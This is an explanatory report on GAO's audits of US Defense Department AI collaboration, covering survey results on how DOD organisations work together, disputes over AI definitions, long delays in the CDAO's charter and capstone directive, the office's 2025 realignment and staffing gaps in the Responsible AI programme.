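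AI spending has become easier to see where DOD buys AI infrastructure separately. The department's fiscal 2027 budget request includes $29.5 billion for AI supercomputers and supporting computing infrastructure, FedScoop reported. DOD requested $874 million for AI development in fiscal 2022, but the two figures cover different things and neither is a total. Money for AI inside an aircraft or ship could still be hidden in that program's budget, as it was when the JAIC tried to count it in 2021.

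## Agreeing on terms and on who is responsible

GAO's third question was how well DOD's organisations worked together on AI. GAO found that they had plenty of contact but no shared definition of AI, and that many were unsure who was responsible for what. It asked DOD for common terms in recommendation 6 and for clear roles in recommendation 7.

### What the survey measured

Much of the evidence came from the survey that GAO ran from June to October 2021. GAO had identified 40 organisations with a role in DOD's AI work, including the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies from outside DOD. GAO surveyed all of them except DOD's Office of the General Counsel, which did not name anyone to answer. Officials returned 54 of the 61 questionnaires, a response rate of 89 percent.

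Respondents said which of the other listed organisations they worked with on AI. For each partner, they rated the extent of the collaboration, described the main joint activities and the methods they used, and explained what helped or hindered the work.

GAO found that 94 percent of them used informal discussions with at least one partner, and 79 percent shared information. One official called informal networking the most effective way to collaborate, but another said individual personalities made collaboration difficult.

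Formal methods were less common. Respondents used working groups and similar bodies in 64 percent of their working relationships, conferences in 44 percent and written agreements in 23 percent. These figures are not directly comparable with the 94 percent, which counts people who used a method at least once. The low figure for written agreements matters for recommendation 7 because an unwritten understanding about who does what can be lost when one of the officials changes jobs.

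GAO called each reported relationship a "collaborative connection". The 54 respondents reported 670 of them, an average of 12.4 each. The nine respondents from the combatant commands, which run US military operations in a region or a field such as cyber, reported 71, an average of 7.9 each.

| Type of organisation | Respondents | Links | Average | Links of moderate or great extent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
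| Defence intelligence agencies | 4 | 83 | 20.8 | 63% |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | 1 | 19 | 19.0 | 66% |
| JAIC | 5 | 94 | 18.8 | 56% |
| Offices of the Secretary of Defense | 9 | 130 | 14.4 | 34% |
| Joint Chiefs of Staff | 7 | 87 | 12.4 | 39% |
| Military services and National Guard | 14 | 157 | 11.2 | 38% |
| Combatant commands | 9 | 71 | 7.9 | 56% |
| Other defence agencies | 5 | 29 | 5.8 | 55% |
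| All | 54 | 670 | 12.4 | 45% |

Each link is one organization's report that it worked with another. If an Army official said the Army worked with Space Command, GAO counted one link, even if Space Command's respondent did not mention the Army. If both reported working together, GAO counted two.

The commands had fewer partners than the Secretary's offices but rated a much larger share of their links as moderate or great, so their low average does not show that they collaborated less. One reason for the difference, according to the respondent from the Secretary's policy office, is that the office consulted many organisations while it wrote AI policies and worked with them less afterwards.

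The number of links does not measure the quality of the work or its results. GAO asked how effective each collaboration was, but its published breakdown covers only the number and extent of the links. The survey was unclassified, so it may also have missed some of the closest cooperation on classified projects.

GAO saw room for improvement in collaboration with the JAIC because respondents rated 49 percent of their 101 links with it as of little or some extent. The figure for all links was 55 percent, so links with the JAIC were slightly stronger than average. But GAO could reasonably expect more from a centre whose job was to spread AI across the department.

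The most direct evidence for recommendation 7 came from the written answers. Respondents from 20 organisations, about half of those surveyed, said unclear roles and responsibilities made collaboration harder. All four respondents from the defence intelligence agencies blamed classification or data-sharing policies, which a document about roles might not fix.

### Seven practices, all partly followed

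GAO then compared DOD's collaboration with seven practices it had drawn up in 2012 for agencies that work together. One analyst rated DOD on each practice and a second checked the ratings. DOD received a rating of "partial" on all seven.

| Practice | What DOD had | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Defining outcomes and monitoring accountability | Internal measures that the JAIC was developing | Full performance measures and milestones |
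| Bridging organisational cultures | The Joint Common Foundation, still in development | Common terms and a shared understanding of AI |
| Identifying and sustaining leadership | A JAIC director who reported to the Deputy Secretary | Fully defined leadership roles |
| Clarifying roles and responsibilities | A steering group, a working group and nine subcommittees | A full definition of the JAIC's role among them |
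| Including relevant participants | A list of the organisations involved | A decision on which of them had to work with the JAIC |
| Identifying and using resources | More money for the JAIC | Enough experts, according to respondents, and a complete list of AI spending |
| Written guidance and agreements | A 2018 memo that set up the JAIC | Detailed expectations and requirements |

Because the seven ratings are identical, the reasons behind them are more useful for judging which problems were worst. On roles, DOD had created a full set of committees, but a senior JAIC official told GAO that the structure did not ensure anyone collaborated with the JAIC. The JAIC's director co-chaired the top committee, the AI Executive Steering Group, but the group was not part of the JAIC. DOD was rewriting the group's charter and had not issued the new version by September 2021. The JAIC-led subcommittees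 were still getting organised, and one respondent said attendance by the services and agencies was poor.

In the 2018 memo, the Deputy Secretary "highly encouraged" the services and other organisations to work with the JAIC on new AI projects, but required them to coordinate only on those costing more than $15 million a year. A service could therefore start a $10 million project without telling the JAIC, and several services could pay for similar work without breaking any rule. GAO was worried about this kind of duplication.

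### A common vocabulary

DOD had defined AI in its 2018 strategy, but only 24 percent of respondents told GAO they used that definition. Half used the one in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, 13 percent took theirs from another strategy or guidance document, and 9 percent had their own.

The act defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. DOD's definition depends on whether a task normally requires human intelligence. Software that predicts when a truck's engine will fail fits the act's definition fairly easily. Under DOD's definition, officials have to decide whether such predictions normally require human intelligence, and they could reasonably disagree.

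The 50 percent figure may be a little high. GAO printed the act's definition in the questionnaire and asked whether the respondent's organisation used it. Only those who said no had to supply another definition. The act had become law only that January, so some organisations would have had to adopt its definition very quickly.

The JAIC was already working on a uniform vocabulary with DOD's Chief Data Officer and the intelligence agencies. GAO asked the Deputy Secretary for a timeline and for guidance directing the organisations involved to agree on terms. GAO hoped common terms would also make it easier to share classified data.

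On 1 September 2023, the CDAO issued the memo *Data Analytics and Artificial Intelligence Lexicon*. It aligned DOD's terms for managing data with a lexicon from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. DOD officials told GAO they would base their AI terms on a glossary of trustworthy AI published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. GAO closed recommendation 6 as implemented.

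Using existing glossaries was sensible because DOD shares data with the intelligence agencies, and its own vocabulary would have added another set of terms to translate. But the evidence for the closure is stronger on data than on AI, where GAO relied on what officials said they planned to do. GAO also mentioned no timeline when it explained the closure, and wrote only that the memo "could" bring the department's organisations closer together.

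Later evidence suggests the work on AI terms was unfinished. In November 2024, more than a year after the memo, the DOD Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, still wanted proof that two forthcoming policy documents would contain "key foundational AI terminology". The DOD definition of AI that GAO gave in October 2026 still had the core wording of the 2018 strategy. There seems to be no newer survey of how many DOD organisations use that definition.

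### The directive on roles

DOD was already drafting an AI directive on roles when GAO did its audit. In October 2021, officials told GAO they expected to finish the draft within 90 days. They gave no date for issuing the directive and no details of what related guidance would contain, so GAO could not judge whether it would solve the problem.

In Recommendation 7, GAO asked DOD to complete guidance and agreements that set out who was responsible for what, how organisations would share data, and how they would make joint decisions about AI. The JAIC already had agreements with several organisations and was open to more, but separate agreements do not make clear across the department who is in charge.

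When the CDAO replaced the JAIC, DOD also had to define the new office's powers. In February 2022, the Deputy Secretary ordered a chartering directive for the CDAO by 1 June. According to the DOD Inspector General, the directive and an accompanying instruction were still drafts in June 2024. Officials blamed the amount of coordination needed across the department and a staff shortage in the office that publishes DOD policies.

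The inspectors had also planned to examine how the CDAO bought and developed AI, but they narrowed the evaluation to strategy and policy after finding that the basic documents were missing. Officials from the CDAO and the Chief Information Officer's office told them that the lack of policy had caused confusion about the CDAO's role. Their accounts support GAO's finding from more than two years earlier, but they come from two headquarters offices and do not show how confused the services were.

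The DOD Inspector General recommended that the CDAO decide which older guidance to cancel or absorb, then get both documents approved. The CDAO neither agreed nor disagreed, but said it was issuing the instruction. The Inspector General left the recommendation open until it could verify that DOD had published both documents.

DOD issued the charter in November 2024, the same month as the Inspector General's report and 29 months after the original deadline. According to GAO, the charter gives the CDAO the main responsibility for overseeing policy on developing and deploying AI. This is an important step, but recommendation 7 also concerns the services and other organisations. DOD planned to define their roles in a separate "capstone directive" but had not published it by August 2025.

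That month, DOD moved the CDAO within the hierarchy and ordered an update of its charter, which was nine months old. In August 2026, officials told GAO they were still coordinating the updated charter and the capstone directive, and estimated that they would finish by April 2027. Five and a half years before that date, they had expected to have a draft in 90 days. The reorganisation explains some of the recent delay, but the original charter was already more than two years late.

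### Moving the CDAO

The CDAO had reported directly to the Deputy Secretary since its creation. In a memo dated 14 August 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg placed it under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, who oversees the department's technology development. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this "an effective demotion".

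Feinberg said he wanted strategy, development and implementation under one official so that DOD could deliver AI faster, with closer ties between researchers, engineers and the people who use their work. He also expected the move to clarify who would look after and pay for the department's large AI platforms in the long term. Supporters argued that it would help take AI from the laboratory to the battlefield.

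This argument is reasonable if the main difficulty is turning research into working systems. A single under secretary can settle disputes between the people who build AI and those who deploy it, and the Deputy Secretary has many other duties.

Critics worried that the office would lose influence. Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who was the JAIC's first director, said that moving an office down from the top of the department sends the message "This isn't a priority". The Congressional Research Service describes a precedent in the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military. The unit once reported to the same under secretary, and senior officials reportedly said this "impeded its influence". Congress later ordered the unit's director to report directly to the Secretary.

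The worry applies especially to recommendation 7, because a capstone directive has to assign duties to the services and to other parts of the Secretary's staff, none of which work for the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The CDAO may find it harder to get their agreement now that it sits one level lower. But the 2026 AI strategy gave the CDAO many department-wide tasks after the move, so the office has not been sidelined. The charter was also late when the CDAO still reported to the Deputy Secretary, which suggests that senior access was not enough to get policy written.

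The Congressional Research Service noted that Congress could set the reporting line by law, or direct GAO to study how different arrangements affect DOD's ability to field AI.

### Coordination problems in Responsible AI

GAO found similar problems in an October 2026 report on DOD's Responsible AI programme, the department's approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. In 2022, DOD set out 64 pieces of work, called lines of effort, to put the approach into practice. According to GAO, the CDAO provides central guidance, and the services and agencies do much of the work. This arrangement depends on the organisations knowing their own tasks and sharing information with each other.

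The main forum for sharing information is the Responsible AI Working Council, which DOD set up in May 2021. CDAO officials acknowledged to GAO that the council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on the GAO report. They said they had other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. The council had resumed meeting but still had no charter defining its members' roles or how often it should meet.

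Officials from four organisations told GAO that during the gap they had faced problems that collaboration would have helped with. Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating tasks from the 2022 plan. The Air Force was building its own oversight system and struggled to find out how others did it. These examples are better evidence of harm than the 2021 survey, in which officials mostly described unclear roles in general terms. They are still only the officials' own accounts, and GAO did not estimate how much time or money was lost because of the gap.

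A charter for the council would help organisations coordinate, but the CDAO was also short of staff. DOD authorised ten Responsible AI positions in 2023, and only three were filled in February 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, GAO reported that the CDAO was unlikely to fill the others while it restructured after the 2025 move. As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of effort were incomplete.

GAO also surveyed ten organisations about one AI project each. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four respondents said their project's requirements were not aligned with the programme's principles. Ten projects are too few to represent the department, and some were at an early stage. But Alissa Czyz, the GAO director in charge of the review, told NPR that the 2021 memo setting out the principles is not a department instruction,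 a weakness that affects every project.

The name of the programme, "Responsible AI", has become less clear. DOD originally used the term for putting its ethical principles into practice. Under the January 2026 strategy, it also means using models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, according to GAO. Officials who learned the term in 2022 could have a quite different idea of what it requires from those who learned it in 2026.

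GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the staff shortage, and DOD agreed to both. NPR reported that DOD had done neither by 22 October, only eight days after GAO published its report.

GAO also asked Congress to consider directing DOD to carry out earlier recommendations on similar AI issues. According to Bot Mutiny, these recommendations concern AI collaboration and the AI workforce and were still open in May 2026. Recommendation 7 is very probably one of them, since it deals with collaboration and was open then.

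The workforce recommendations probably come from a separate audit, in which GAO asked the CDAO for a timeline for defining and identifying DOD's AI staff. DOD partially agreed and planned to label the relevant jobs in its personnel records by September 2026, but said it needed more money to do everything GAO asked.

Congress could pass a law requiring DOD to finish the capstone directive by a set date, but that would not guarantee a useful document. DOD could meet the deadline by listing every organisation's duties in general terms and leaving the hard questions, such as who decides when two services want to build the same thing, for later agreements.
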